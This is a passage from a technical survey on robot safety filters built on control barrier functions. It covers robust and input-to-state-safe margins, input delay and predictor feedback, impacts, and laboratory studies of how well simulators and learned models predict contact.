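Engineers can measure the second difference in the simulator as often as they like, but measuring the first requires the real robot. A low training error therefore limits only part of $e$. The training error is also an average, whereas $\varepsilon$ has to hold for every state and command the filter might use. Vamsi and colleagues prove an error bound for cases where the barrier function is itself a network.

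### When mass cancels

Mass has so far been absent from the example because grip limited the braking. A floor can supply a horizontal force of at most $\mu m g$, where $m$ is the mass and $g$ here is gravity. Dividing by $m$ leaves a deceleration of $\mu g$, whatever the cart weighs. Brakes also have a largest force $F$ of their own, and dividing that by the mass does not remove it. The hardest possible braking is the smaller of the two:

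$$a_{\max} = \min\left( \mu g,\; \frac{F}{m} \right).$$

If the brakes can supply at most 400 newtons, grip limits how hard an empty 50-kilogram cart can brake on the dusty floor. Its wheels slide above 343 newtons, so it needs 1.17 metres to stop from 4 metres per second. An error of a few kilograms in its mass doesn't change that distance. With a 50-kilogram load, grip would allow 687 newtons, so the brakes become the limit. The deceleration falls to 4 metres per second squared, and the stopping distance rises to 2 metres. The limit changes from grip to brakes at a total mass of about 58 kilograms. Tests with an empty cart would therefore suggest that mass hardly matters, but that result would not hold for a loaded one.

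If the filter commands a force instead of an acceleration, mass also matters for commands well below the limit, because a cart twice as heavy as the model assumes gets half the deceleration from every command. For a robot arm, an unknown payload pulls the arm down and weakens the effect of each motor.

### Two repairs and their price

The direct repair is a worst-case margin. The filter requires the predicted rate to exceed the usual limit by as much as the error could take away:

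$$\nabla h\cdot(f+gu) \;\ge\; -kh + \varepsilon .$$

The true rate is then at least $-kh$, so the original safe set is forward invariant again. *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (Alan, Molnar and colleagues, 2023) traces this form to a 2018 paper by Mrdjan Jankovic and shows that many later methods differ only in how they compute the added term.

On the slope, the margin makes the cart brake 0.49 metres per second squared harder, which exactly offsets the slope's effect. At the edge of the safe set, however, the filter was already commanding all the braking the floor could supply, so it now commands 10.3 metres per second squared and the floor supplies only 9.81. A margin on the rate works only if the robot has control force in reserve. Otherwise, engineers have to shrink the safe set. For the cart, that means computing the stopping distance from the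 worst floor and the longest delay they expect.

The cost is speed. The last column below gives the fastest the cart may travel with an obstacle 1 metre away.

| Assumed friction | Assumed delay | Stopping distance from 4 m/s | Speed allowed at 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | none | 0.82 m | 4.4 m/s |
| 1.0 | 0.1 s | 1.22 m | 3.6 m/s |
| 0.7 | none | 1.17 m | 3.7 m/s |
| 0.7 | 0.1 s | 1.57 m | 3.1 m/s |
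| 0.3 | 0.1 s | 3.12 m | 2.1 m/s |

An engineer who knows only that the friction coefficient is at least 0.3 has to cut the original speed by just over half on every floor, including those with good grip. Knowing that the coefficient is at least 0.7 would reduce that cut to less than a third.

Alan and colleagues simulated a 2-kilogram weight balanced on a 1-metre rod, with a sideways push of up to 2 newtons that the filter's model left out. When the filter had the correct bound on this push, the pendulum stayed in the safe set. With half the true bound, the pendulum left the set, and with twice the bound, it stayed within a smaller part of the set. Their theorem gives the boundary of the guaranteed region in each case, but using it requires the true bound, which an engineer who has guessed wrongly does not know.

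Input-to-state safety is the other standard repair. It accepts that the guaranteed set will grow and gives the engineer control over how much. Suppose a disturbance $w$ of size at most $\delta$ adds to the command, so that the robot receives $u + w$. The filter enforces

$$\nabla h\cdot(f+gu) \;\ge\; -kh + \frac{\|\nabla h\cdot g\|^2}{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a positive number the engineer picks. The disturbance can lower $h$ at a rate of at most $\|\nabla h\cdot g\|\,\delta$. Completing the square shows that the added term cancels all of this except $\eta\delta^2/4$, so the guaranteed set becomes

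$$h \;\ge\; -\frac{\eta\,\delta^2}{4k} .$$

The filter does not contain $\delta$, so an engineer can build it first and work out later how large a violation a given disturbance could cause. For the cart on the slope, $\eta = 0.5$ (in metres and seconds) makes the filter brake 0.8 metres per second squared harder at 4 metres per second, and 0.2 harder at 1 metre per second. If the brakes can supply that, the overrun is at most 1 centimetre. On a slope twice as steep, it is at most 4 centimetres, because the bound grows with the square of the disturbance.

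Kolathaya and Ames show that a small disturbance can make the state grow without limit when a filter has no protection against it. In their example, $\dot x = -x + x^2u$ and the safe states are those with $x \le 2$. A command of zero is safe, since $x$ then shrinks towards zero. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the command, starting from $x=2$, $x$ goes to infinity in about 0.7 seconds, because the disturbance is multiplied by $x^2$ and its effect increases as $x$ grows. Adding $-x^2$ to the command keeps $x$ below 2.25 under the same disturbance.

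This repair again makes the controller more cautious, because the extra term acts even when there is no disturbance. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) reduces this caution by letting $\eta$ increase with $h$, so that the extra braking is strong near the edge of the safe set and fades deep inside it. The system can also stay within a smaller set than the theory guarantees. In Alan and colleagues' pendulum simulations with this repair, the weight never left the original safe set, although the theory guaranteed only that it would stay within a larger one.

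Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tested the method on a full-size truck tractor without a trailer. Their filter used a simple model that left out the complicated behaviour of the brakes. It was safe in simulation, but on the road the truck failed to keep its distance when the vehicle ahead braked hard. After this failed test, they measured the difference between commanded and actual acceleration on the real truck, treated it as the disturbance, and redesigned the filter, which then kept the truck at a safe distance. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies the same enlarged-set guarantee to a humanoid.

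Both repairs become less conservative as the bound gets tighter. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) starts with a wide range of possible parameters and narrows it using data from the running system.

### Errors that grow with the command

The slope pushes the cart equally hard whatever the filter does. It is an error in the drift, the part of the motion that $f$ describes. An error in $g$, the effect of the command, is different because the filter's own correction makes it larger. Writing the drift error as $\tilde f$ and the error in the command's effect as $\tilde g$,

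$$e(x,u) = \tilde f(x) + \tilde g(x)\,u .$$

Let $\varepsilon_f$ and $\varepsilon_g$ be bounds on $\|\nabla h\cdot\tilde f\|$ and $\|\nabla h\cdot\tilde g\|$. A worst-case filter then has to satisfy

$$\nabla h\cdot(f+gu) - \varepsilon_f - \varepsilon_g\|u\| \;\ge\; -kh .$$

A robot with enough motor force can overcome $\varepsilon_f$ by pushing harder, but it can overcome $\varepsilon_g$ only if the modelled effect of the command is larger than the possible error in that effect. For example, if worn brakes deliver between 70 and 130 per cent of the commanded deceleration, the filter has to command 1.43 times the deceleration it needs. If they might deliver between 0 and 200 per cent, no command guarantees any braking, however strong the brakes are.

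Errors in the command's effect are also harder to notice than drift errors such as the slope, which show up in every second of a log. In a log of gentle driving the commands are small, so $\tilde g u$ is small too, and a network can fit the log well while being badly wrong about hard braking. Friction is the worst case, because on the dusty floor the cart follows commands exactly up to 6.87 metres per second squared, and commanding more than that has no further effect. *Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty* (2020) calls uncertainty about commands' effects a major challenge for guarantees based on data, and notes that collecting enough data to remove it can be expensive or damage the machine.

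With several motors, the term $\|u\|$ also generally turns the filter's quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which is still convex but takes more computation to solve. *Safe Control Synthesis with Uncertain Dynamics and Constraints* (2022) reaches this form by replacing the exact worst case, which is hard to compute, with a simpler bound that is more cautious than the worst case requires. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* (2021) also arrives at a cone program, for errors that enter between the command and the machine.

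### Why an impact defeats the bound

All these results need a finite $\varepsilon$, preferably a small one, and contact makes this difficult. For example, a 30-kilogram cart carrying a loose 10-kilogram crate brakes, and the crate slides forward and hits the front rail while moving 2 metres per second faster than the cart. If the crate stays against the rail, the cart's speed jumps by 0.5 metres per second, say from 4.0 to 4.5, within about 2 milliseconds.

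With the friction coefficient back at 1.0, the stopping distance rises by 22 centimetres in those 2 milliseconds. On average, $h$ falls at 108 metres per second, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least that large. With $k = 3$, the guaranteed set then reaches 36 metres past the obstacle. This bound is true but useless, because the collision with the rail lowered $h$ by only 22 centimetres. In a perfectly rigid model, where the jump takes no time, no finite $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

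This can happen even when the model expects the impact. Suppose a learned model correctly predicts that a foot will land, but predicts the landing 5 milliseconds too late. During those 5 milliseconds, its error is as large as the whole contact acceleration, which was about 3,100 metres per second squared for the falling block in the previous section. Its worst-case error would be enormous even if its errors were tiny everywhere else. Engineers can get a more useful result by bounding how far one impact may lower $h$ and keeping that distance in reserve, which is 22 centimetres for the crate. They then have to know how hard and how often impacts occur, and the reserve has to recover between them.

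### Delay and prediction

With a delay $\tau$ between command and effect, the equation of motion becomes

$$\dot x(t) = f(x(t)) + g(x(t))\,u(t-\tau) .$$

A filter that checks the barrier condition at the present state is checking the wrong state, because its command will act on wherever the robot is $\tau$ seconds later. Predictor feedback corrects this. The filter stores the commands it has already sent but which have not yet taken effect. Starting from the measured state, it runs the model forward through those commands:

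$$x_p(t) = x(t) + \int_0^{\tau} \Big( f(x(t+s)) + g(x(t+s))\,u(t+s-\tau) \Big)\,ds .$$

The filter then chooses the new command so that the barrier condition holds at $x_p$. If the prediction is exact, $x_p$ obeys the ordinary equation of motion without a delay, and the original theorem applies to it. The guarantee does not cover only the first $\tau$ seconds, when old commands are still arriving and the filter cannot change them.

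If the cart with the box 1 metre ahead was coasting, the predictor puts it 0.6 metres from the box, still moving at 4 metres per second. $h$ is now $-0.22$, even with the wrong friction coefficient. A filter with this predictor would have started braking earlier for a wall detected from farther away, but it couldn't have stopped the cart in time for an obstacle that first appeared at 1 metre.

The prediction depends on both the delay and the dynamics. If an engineer believes the delay is 0.05 seconds when it is actually 0.1, the coasting cart's predicted position is off by 20 centimetres. If the delay is right but the friction is wrong, the prediction fails once braking commands are waiting to take effect. After 0.1 seconds of commanded full braking, the model predicts a speed of 3.0 metres per second, but the cart on the dusty floor is still moving at 3.3. So predictor feedback adds a second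 place where model error enters the filter, and a longer delay gives the error more time to build up.

Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, make the method practical for a digital controller, which updates its command at fixed intervals and holds it constant in between. If the delay is a whole number of intervals, the filter only has to store that many past commands. Their safety theorem requires an accurate model, and a corollary allows errors that stay within a known set. They tested the barrier conditions on a simulated Segway that had to stay within half a metre of its starting point. A filter without a margin for these effects succeeded at 40 updates a second but failed at 20, and it also failed with a delay of 30 milliseconds. The two failures are probably related, since holding each command for 50 milliseconds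 makes it about 25 milliseconds old on average. Their robust version stayed within the limit.

Vehicles have longer delays. In *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021), Molnar, Kiss and colleagues put the delay of a passenger car at about 0.5 to 1 second. They simulated a car with a 1-second delay following another. A filter that ignored the delay let the follower get closer than the safe distance, even when the leader held a steady speed. With a predictor that assumed the leader's speed would stay constant, the follower was safe until the leader braked. They then assumed that the leader could change speed by at most 2.5 metres per second squared. Over 1 second, the prediction could then be wrong by up to 2.5 metres per second in the leader's speed and 1.25 metres in its position. A filter with a margin for both errors kept the follower safe, though somewhat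 further back than necessary. The margin for errors in predicting the follower's own state includes a term proportional to the size of the command, so delay can bring back the difficulty described in the previous subsections.

In *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control*, Molnar, Alan and colleagues (2022) compared ways to handle a 0.5-second delay in simulations of an automated truck. They got the best results by predicting across the known delay and using input-to-state safety for the remaining model error. One could instead skip the predictor and treat the whole delay as a disturbance, but most of a known delay's effect is predictable, so this makes the safety margin larger than necessary.

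The delay itself may be uncertain or vary, for example when commands travel over a shared network. Bekiaris-Liberis and Krstic (2012), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Predictor Feedback Laws to Time- and State-Dependent Delay Perturbations*, prove that a predictor designed for a constant delay still stabilises the system locally if the error in the delay and its rate of change are small enough. This result doesn't guarantee safety, because a robot could hit a wall before settling near its target.

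For safety, Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, compare the command computed from the estimated future state with the one the true future state would have produced. They treat the difference as a disturbance of size at most $\delta$. In their controller the filter adjusts the rate of change of the command, which lets them treat the limit on the brakes as a second barrier function. To each barrier condition they add

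$$r_1(h)\,\|b\| + r_2(h)\,\|b\|^2 ,$$

where $b$ measures how strongly the filter's adjustment affects that barrier, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are positive and increase towards the edge of the safe set. The first term acts as a worst-case margin and the second as the term from input-to-state safety. If $\delta$ is no larger than $r_1(0)$, the original set stays forward invariant. If it is larger, the guarantee covers an inflated set that grows with the excess. The form of the terms comes from Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, whose method does not require the size of the uncertainty when the engineer designs the filter. An engineer still needs a bound on it to know which set the filter protects.

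Kiss and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated cruise control. A car starts 105 metres behind another, travelling at 20 metres per second while the leader holds 14. Its nominal controller is set to reach 24 metres per second. The car may brake at no more than 1.96 metres per second squared, and its commands take effect after 1.2 seconds. The safe distance is 3 metres plus 1.8 seconds of travel, plus the distance needed to slow to the leader's speed. When both cars travel at 14 metres per second, this is about 28 metres.

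A filter that ignored the delay braked too late, then broke both the distance limit and the braking limit. With an exact predictor, the car followed the same acceleration curve as a car without a delay, 1.2 seconds later, and kept within both limits. The researchers then set the predictor's delay to 0.6 seconds, half the true value, and the car broke the distance limit again. The added terms corrected this by making the car brake earlier, which kept it within both limits.

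Adding the terms can leave the filter's program without a solution. Kiss and colleagues show that a distance limit and a braking limit that are compatible under perfect prediction may conflict once each has a margin, and they give a condition that engineers can check beforehand. In the cruise-control test, only the delay was wrong. The predictor used the car's exact equations of motion, and the lead car never changed speed. On a road with unknown grip, the 1.96 metres per second squared in the formula for the safe distance would also be uncertain.

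## Laboratory tests of contact prediction

A filter's guarantee needs a bound on the model error, and engineers can only bound the error in contact predictions by comparing them with real motion. Researchers record an object or a robot as it lands or slides, start a simulator or learned model from the same state, and measure how far the predicted motion diverges from the recorded one. Many use a single cube. In the air a cube only falls and spins, which is easy to compute, so nearly all the error comes from the landing.

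### Tossed cubes and a jumping robot

*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared the predictions of three physics engines with 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. An optimiser searched for the friction coefficient, stiffness and damping that gave each engine its lowest average error over all the tosses, so the comparison shows each engine at its best. The errors below are averages over the cube's whole path.

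| Engine | Position error | Rotation error | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.4 cm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 2.5 cm | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 1.5 cm | 16.5° | 0.36 |

These are good results for a tumbling cube and only three adjustable numbers, but the rotation error varied widely between tosses. Its standard deviation was at least 20 degrees in every engine, about as large as the average. In most tosses, Drake and Bullet made small errors in the bounce that had little effect. Occasionally the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and it came to rest on a different face. All three engines predicted some of the same tosses poorly. In many of these, an edge or corner struck the table with friction, but the researchers found no property that cleanly separated them from the rest.

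MuJoCo's larger error is consistent with its softened contact. Its impacts lasted longer, with lower peak forces, and the cube sank deeper into the table. The ranking may not hold for current versions, because Drake has since adopted a newer solver. The researchers also tried Isaac Gym, but users could not yet adjust the softness of its contacts, and it predicted the tosses poorly.

For a harder test, they used 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. They started the Drake and MuJoCo simulators just before the feet landed, applied the torques recorded at the real motors, and compared the next 50 milliseconds of simulated and real motion. Both simulators closely reproduced how the pelvis slowed down, including its changes in speed during the impact. The simulators were least accurate when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet. In those landings, the simulated robot twisted about its contact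 points more sharply than the real one, perhaps because a real foot touches the ground over an area, which resists twisting, while both simulators modeled contact at single points.

Acosta and colleagues conclude that simulators can be suitable for designing and verifying controllers that deal with impacts, and that engineers don't need to identify contact parameters extensively. Their evidence supports the first conclusion for bulk motion, since two engines with different contact models both predicted the main movement of Cassie, a complicated machine, during a violent landing. The second conclusion holds better for stiffness and damping than for friction. A wide range of stiffness and damping values worked about equally well, but the cube's error rose quickly as the friction coefficient moved away from its best-fitting value.

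### What a fitted friction coefficient measures

The researchers also measured the cube's friction coefficient directly, by tilting the surface until the cube slid, and got 0.18. None of the fitted values in the table matches this, and Bullet's is more than three times Drake's, although the cube and surface were the same throughout.

The likely reason is that the optimiser uses friction to make up for other errors. For example, if a simulator loses too little energy in a bounce, extra friction can make up the difference. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each contact model may need its own value to allow for effects it leaves out. The fitted coefficient then depends on the simulator as well as the cube and the table, so a value that works in that simulator can be badly wrong elsewhere.

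If an object slides across this table at 2 metres per second, Coulomb's law gives a stopping distance of 1.13 metres with the measured friction coefficient, 0.57 metres with Bullet's fitted value, and 2.04 metres with Drake's. An engineer who copied Bullet's value into a filter's stopping formula would halve the calculated distance, even though that value made Bullet's own predictions as accurate as possible.

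*TwinTrack* (2025) fits contact models to video of unfamiliar objects. It notes that because these models simplify real contact, the fitted parameters can reproduce the observed motion well but differ from the true ones. A close match to recorded motion is therefore weak evidence that the friction coefficient is correct.

The Cassie jumps gave fitted coefficients of 0.45 in Drake and 0.43 in MuJoCo. This agreement looks reassuring, but it tells us almost nothing, because Cassie's feet did not slip. While a foot sticks, the sideways force stays below the limit that the coefficient sets. Let $r$ be the largest ratio of sideways force to normal force in a recording:

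$$ r = \max \frac{\|f_t\|}{f_n} . $$

Under Coulomb's law, every coefficient above $r$ produces the same motion. The recording therefore gives only a lower bound on friction, even if the researchers add more similar jumps. When they varied the coefficient in the simulated jumps, the error hardly changed.

Similarly, if a delivery cart never brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared, an engineer can infer from its log only that the friction coefficient is at least 0.31. To learn more, the engineer has to brake hard enough to make the wheels slide, briefly losing some control of the cart.

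### Stiff contact and smooth networks

A learned dynamics model has errors of its own on top of the simulator's. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, tried to isolate the part of this error caused by hard, sudden contact. They worked entirely in simulation so that they knew the true model exactly. They rolled a cube like a die in MuJoCo and varied the stiffness of its contact with the ground, adjusting the damping to match and keeping everything else the same.

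| Setting | Stiffness, N/(kg m) | Greatest depth of the cube in the ground, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2,500 | 12 mm |
| Medium | 300 | 26 mm |
| Soft | 100 | 40 mm |

Even in the hard setting, which is close to MuJoCo's default, the 10-centimetre cube sinks by more than a tenth of its width. Most real objects deform too little to see. The researchers added position errors of about a millimetre and angle errors of about a degree to imitate camera tracking. They chose the best network design and training settings separately for each stiffness, to make the comparison fair to the hard setting.

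They split the error on new data into three parts:

$$ E_{\text{test}} = E_{\text{true}} + \left(E_{\text{train}} - E_{\text{true}}\right) + \left(E_{\text{test}} - E_{\text{train}}\right). $$

$E_{\text{true}}$ is the error of MuJoCo when it starts from the noisy measurements. It isn't zero, because a small error in the starting state changes when and how a corner lands. The second part is the network's failure to fit its training data, and the third is its extra error on rolls it has not seen.

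All three parts of the error were larger for harder contact. The true model's single-step squared error was about 26 times as large at the hard setting as at the soft one, but it made up only about half of the hard networks' training error. The network's own excess training error was nearly ten times as large at the hard setting. Increasing the training set from 50 to 5,000 rolls reduced the extra error on new rolls more than a hundredfold for soft and medium contact, but less than tenfold for hard contact.

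The researchers then had the networks predict 50 steps in a row, about a third of a second. Networks trained on 5,000 hard rolls did worse than networks trained on 50 soft ones, so stiffness alone had made the data at least a hundred times less useful. The networks' errors in both position and rotation were at least ten times those of the true model, so noise made only a small part of the error unavoidable.

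A simpler example shows why networks have this trouble. Suppose a small mass is 10 millimetres above the floor, the time step is 10 milliseconds, and gravity is negligible during the step. If the mass is falling at 0.9 metres per second, it doesn't reach the floor, so its next speed is still 0.9. At 1.1 metres per second, it lands and stops, so its next speed is zero. The true next speed drops abruptly to zero at 1.0. A network trained on only these two cases will probably interpolate smoothly between them and predict about 0.45 at the midpoint, but the real mass would either still be falling at full speed or be at rest.

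Common training methods tend to find the smoothest function that fits the data, and engineers often encourage this with weight decay, a penalty on large network parameters. This is sensible for most problems, because noise is jagged and the underlying function is smooth. At an impact, however, the underlying function jumps, and the network smooths the jump away as if it were noise. When Parmar and colleagues searched for the best training settings, the networks for hard contact did best with no weight decay, while the others did better with some.

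An engineer who trains a filter's model in simulation therefore faces a trade-off. Softer contact makes the simulator easier to learn, which lowers the training error. But it also makes the simulator behave less like the real robot, and the training error does not measure this difference.

### Identical pushes, different outcomes

Most dynamics models predict one outcome for each state and command, so their accuracy is limited by how repeatable real outcomes are. Several experiments at MIT measured this repeatability. An industrial robot pushed steel objects across a flat surface with a thin rod. *Latest Datasets and Technologies Presented in the Workshop on Grasping and Manipulation* (2016) describes the resulting dataset, which varies the surface material, the object's shape, the point of contact, and the direction, speed and acceleration of the push.

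Bauza and Rodriguez (2017), in *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing*, added 100 repetitions of each of more than 300 pushes, all only 1 centimetre long. The standard deviation of the outcome was between 10 and 40 per cent of the expected movement, and some pushes were up to ten times as variable as others. The tracking equipment was precise enough that most of this variation must have come from the pushing itself. For some pushes the outcomes fell into separate groups, so a model that predicts the average of two groups predicts a movement that rarely happens, much as the network did for the falling mass.

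They also trained a statistical model that predicts the average outcome of a push and how much outcomes vary. With about 100 examples, it was more accurate than a standard physics formula for pushing. With the full training set, its squared error was about half the formula's. It stopped improving before 1,000 examples, which is about five minutes of pushing. Sliding friction at low speed seems much easier to learn than impacts, perhaps because the object moves smoothly throughout.

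Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, asked where the variation comes from. They analysed runs of 2,000 identical 15-centimetre pushes on each of four surfaces. The pushes turned the block by roughly 70 to 80 degrees on average. The table gives the standard deviation of the final angle and the error that remained after they accounted for the block's initial orientation.

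| Surface | Spread in final angle | Error after allowing for starting direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plywood | 4.7° | 2.1° |
| Polyurethane | 4.5° | 1.1° |
| ABS plastic | 3.2° | 3.0° |
| Delrin plastic | 1.3° | 1.3° |

The pushes were identical relative to the block, but the block did not always face the same way on the table. Friction on these surfaces depended on the direction of sliding, as one might expect with wood grain. For plywood and polyurethane, this dependence, which the usual model leaves out, caused most of the apparent randomness. On polyurethane, accounting for direction also reduced the error in one position coordinate from 11.4 to 1.6 millimetres. On the two plastics, direction explained little of the variation in angle. The researchers attribute much of the remaining scatter there to wear, since hundreds of pushes over the same area had changed the surface.

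A filter has to handle these two causes differently. If a missing variable causes the variation, engineers can add that variable to the model and use a smaller safety margin. If wear causes the variation, a margin that was large enough at first may be too small a few months later.

After each push, the robot dragged the block back to the middle by an off-centre ring. On every surface except polyurethane, this cycle kept returning the block to one or two directions, so hundreds of pushes started from them. A model trained on these 2,000 pushes would have seen far fewer than 2,000 distinct situations. Ma and Rodriguez reproduced the effect in a simulation of plywood with direction-dependent friction, in which the block settled into a stable direction in fewer than 50 cycles.

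### How much contact-aware learning recovers

If networks fit sudden jumps poorly, one remedy is to have them learn smooth quantities and leave the jumps to a contact solver. *ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) did this with the cube tosses that Acosta and colleagues later used. Its model learns the distance between the cube and the table and how friction acts at each contact point, both of which change gradually as the cube moves. A standard solver then computes the contact forces from these quantities.

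Training the model involves searching, at each recorded step, for the contact forces that best explain the change in the cube's motion. The search penalises overlap between the cube and the table, forces that act across a gap, and friction that doesn't oppose the sliding. Unlike many contact simulation problems, this search is convex, because the final motion is already known and only the forces have to be found.

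With 32 training tosses, this method predicted position about as well as an ordinary network trained on 256, and it predicted rotation better. The ordinary network's predictions had the cube sinking into the table by more than 20 per cent of its width on average, and more data barely helped. Real recordings contain no examples of this, so once the network had predicted such a state, it had no relevant training data for predicting the next one. The best version of the structured model averaged just under 2 per cent. However, it requires the cube's mass and free-flight motion to be known exactly, and it assumes rigid bodies that do not bounce.

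Xu, Heiden and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Robot Dynamics*, use less built-in physics. They keep a simulator's collision detection and replace the part that computes forces and accelerations with a network. They trained the network first on tosses from the Warp simulator, then on real ones. They compared several models on 85 real tosses kept out of training.

| Model | Position error | Rotation error |
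|---|---|---|
| Warp simulator | 3.6 cm | 21.9° |
| Xu and colleagues' network, real tosses only | 2.3 cm | 15.8° |
| Xu and colleagues' network, simulated then real tosses | 1.8 cm | 15.2° |
| Method of Pfrommer and colleagues | 1.7 cm | 13.9° |

Learning from real tosses halved the simulator's position error and cut its rotation error by about a third. The general-purpose network performed nearly as well as the specialised method and adapted in less than ten minutes, compared with 12 hours of training for the specialised method.

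However, Acosta and colleagues tuned three parameters in Drake and got a position error of 1.4 centimetres and a rotation error of 16.5 degrees. The two results are not strictly comparable, because they come from different tosses and Drake was scored on the tosses used to tune it. Even so, learning seems to have gained little over careful tuning on this task.

Researchers disagree about how far the choice of network can solve the problem. Graph neural networks represent objects as connected points and compute how the points affect each other. *Learning Differentiable Tensegrity Dynamics using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) cites them as evidence against earlier work suggesting that networks cannot learn rigid contact. *Scaling Face Interaction Graph Networks to Real World Scenes* (2024) goes further, saying that with reasonably few real trajectories they can become more accurate than a fitted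 physics simulator. But when Xu and colleagues ran one published graph network on their 85 tosses, its position error was 3.2 centimetres, only slightly lower than Warp's.

The source of the training data may matter as much as the network's design. *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) describes a graph network trained only on data from a version of MuJoCo that the researchers had fitted to real contacts. The network's errors were similar to those of the fitted MuJoCo, though slightly lower for position, and well below those of another engine, Brax, even after the researchers had fitted it too. Most of the network's accuracy presumably came from the fitted simulator.

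Robot hands are a harder test, because fingers make and break contact repeatedly. In *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics*, Jing, Bandi and colleagues (2026) gave a network one extra input indicating whether any fingertip was touching the object. The network first predicts when contact will occur, then uses that prediction to predict the object's motion. They trained it on thousands of simulated movements, then on a small amount of real data from a hand with touch sensors. The contact signal reduced the squared prediction error by about 10 per cent compared with the same network without it.

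Simulated training data made a larger difference. With it, the predicted final position of a single object was within 5 centimetres of the real one in 73.7 per cent of trials, compared with 52.6 per cent for a network trained only on real data. With several objects, the figures were 64.7 and 47.1 per cent. These percentages would fit 19 single-object trials and 17 multi-object trials, so the test may have been small. Jing and colleagues report that errors still build up over long predictions, especially when contact changes often. *TwinTrack* likewise recommends its learned contact model for predicting one or a few steps ahead, although its longer simulations look convincing next to the video.

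The most economical approach corrects only the collisions. In *CLASH*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 100,000 simulated collisions from MuJoCo to predict the velocities after an impact from the velocities before it, the friction and the damping. They then recorded ten real collisions in which a robot arm struck a block. They first used these to estimate the contact parameters while keeping the network fixed, then trained the network on them for only ten steps to keep it from memorising them. The finished simulator uses the network for collisions and MuJoCo for everything else.

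A prediction counted as correct if its relative error was below 10 per cent. For a half-cylinder, a tuned MuJoCo simulation got 64 per cent of predictions right, and a network trained on simulated collisions and ten real ones got 76 per cent right. The share rose from 50 to 55 per cent for a square block and from 49 to 54 per cent for a triangular one. A network trained on the ten real collisions alone did worse than MuJoCo on all three shapes, so the improvement depended on the simulated collisions.

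He and colleagues also used the simulator to plan single strikes that should send a block to a chosen position and angle. On the real robot, the corrected simulator reduced the average position error from 2.2–2.5 centimetres to 1.6–1.9 centimetres. The angle error fell by almost half for the half-cylinder, but stayed at about 71 degrees for the square and rose slightly for the triangle, from 38 to 42 degrees. The researchers suspect the cause is friction that resists turning on the spot. MuJoCo still computes this friction, and a better collision model can't correct errors that arise while the block slides after the strike. Each new shape also needs its own network.

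### Feedback, delay and safety limits

A tossed cube has no motors, and the rod in the pushing experiments follows a path fixed in advance. In the Cassie test, Acosta and colleagues replayed recorded torques so that the controller's reactions would not affect the comparison. Leaving out feedback is a good way to test a contact model, but the results don't show what happens when a robot with a safety filter reacts to what it senses.

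Feedback can make prediction errors less harmful. A filter that checks a barrier condition measures the state again at every control step, so its model mainly has to be accurate over the next few milliseconds. The errors that build up over a third of a second in Parmar and colleagues' test matter more for a predictive filter that plans that far ahead. But feedback can also make errors worse. If a foot slips slightly, the controller may push harder, and a wrong estimate of the command's effect then matters more. The robot may also reach states that no recording contains. A replay of fixed torques can't show these effects of feedback.

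The Cassie test also removes latency. The researchers used the torques measured at the motors rather than those the controller requested, because the motors respond late. A filter has to predict from the requested torques, so its error over the same 50 milliseconds would include error from the motors' delay as well as from the contact model.

None of these experiments used a safety filter on the robot. The closest is a second test by He and colleagues, in which a policy had to knock a half-cylinder along a marked strip with repeated strikes. The policy lost reward in training when the half-cylinder left the strip, but nothing checked its commands on the real robot. Training in the corrected simulator raised completed runs from 4 to 8 out of 10 on the easiest route and from 1 to 5 on the hardest. The reported results cover completed routes and segments, but not how often the half-cylinder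 left the strip.

The usual error measures also ignore direction. Suppose a model predicts that a robot hand will leave a bottle 4 centimetres from the edge of a table. The bottle is safe if it ends up 5 centimetres farther from the edge than predicted and falls if it ends up 5 centimetres closer, but an average position error counts both errors equally. Engineers could use the existing recordings to account for direction by choosing a safety function $h$ and calculating, for each toss or push, how far the predicted $h$ was above the real one.

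## Training across randomised simulators

No single setting of friction, stiffness and damping made a simulator reproduce all the recorded tosses and jumps. Domain randomisation avoids having to choose one setting by training a policy across many simulators with different physical parameters. The method has produced some of the best-known transfers from simulation to hardware. It helps a safety filter's dynamics model much less, because the filter needs correct predictions for one particular robot.

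### One simulator per episode

Engineers first choose which physical parameters to vary and how widely. Call the list of parameters $\xi$ and the distribution they come from $\rho$. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a value of $\xi$ and sets up a simulator with it. The policy runs in that simulator, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy according to the rewards, and the program draws again. The aim is to maximise

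$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}\left[\; \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(x_t,u_t) \;\Big|\; \pi,\xi \Big] \right],$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The inner average is the policy's expected return in one simulator, and the outer average runs over all the simulators that $\rho$ can produce.

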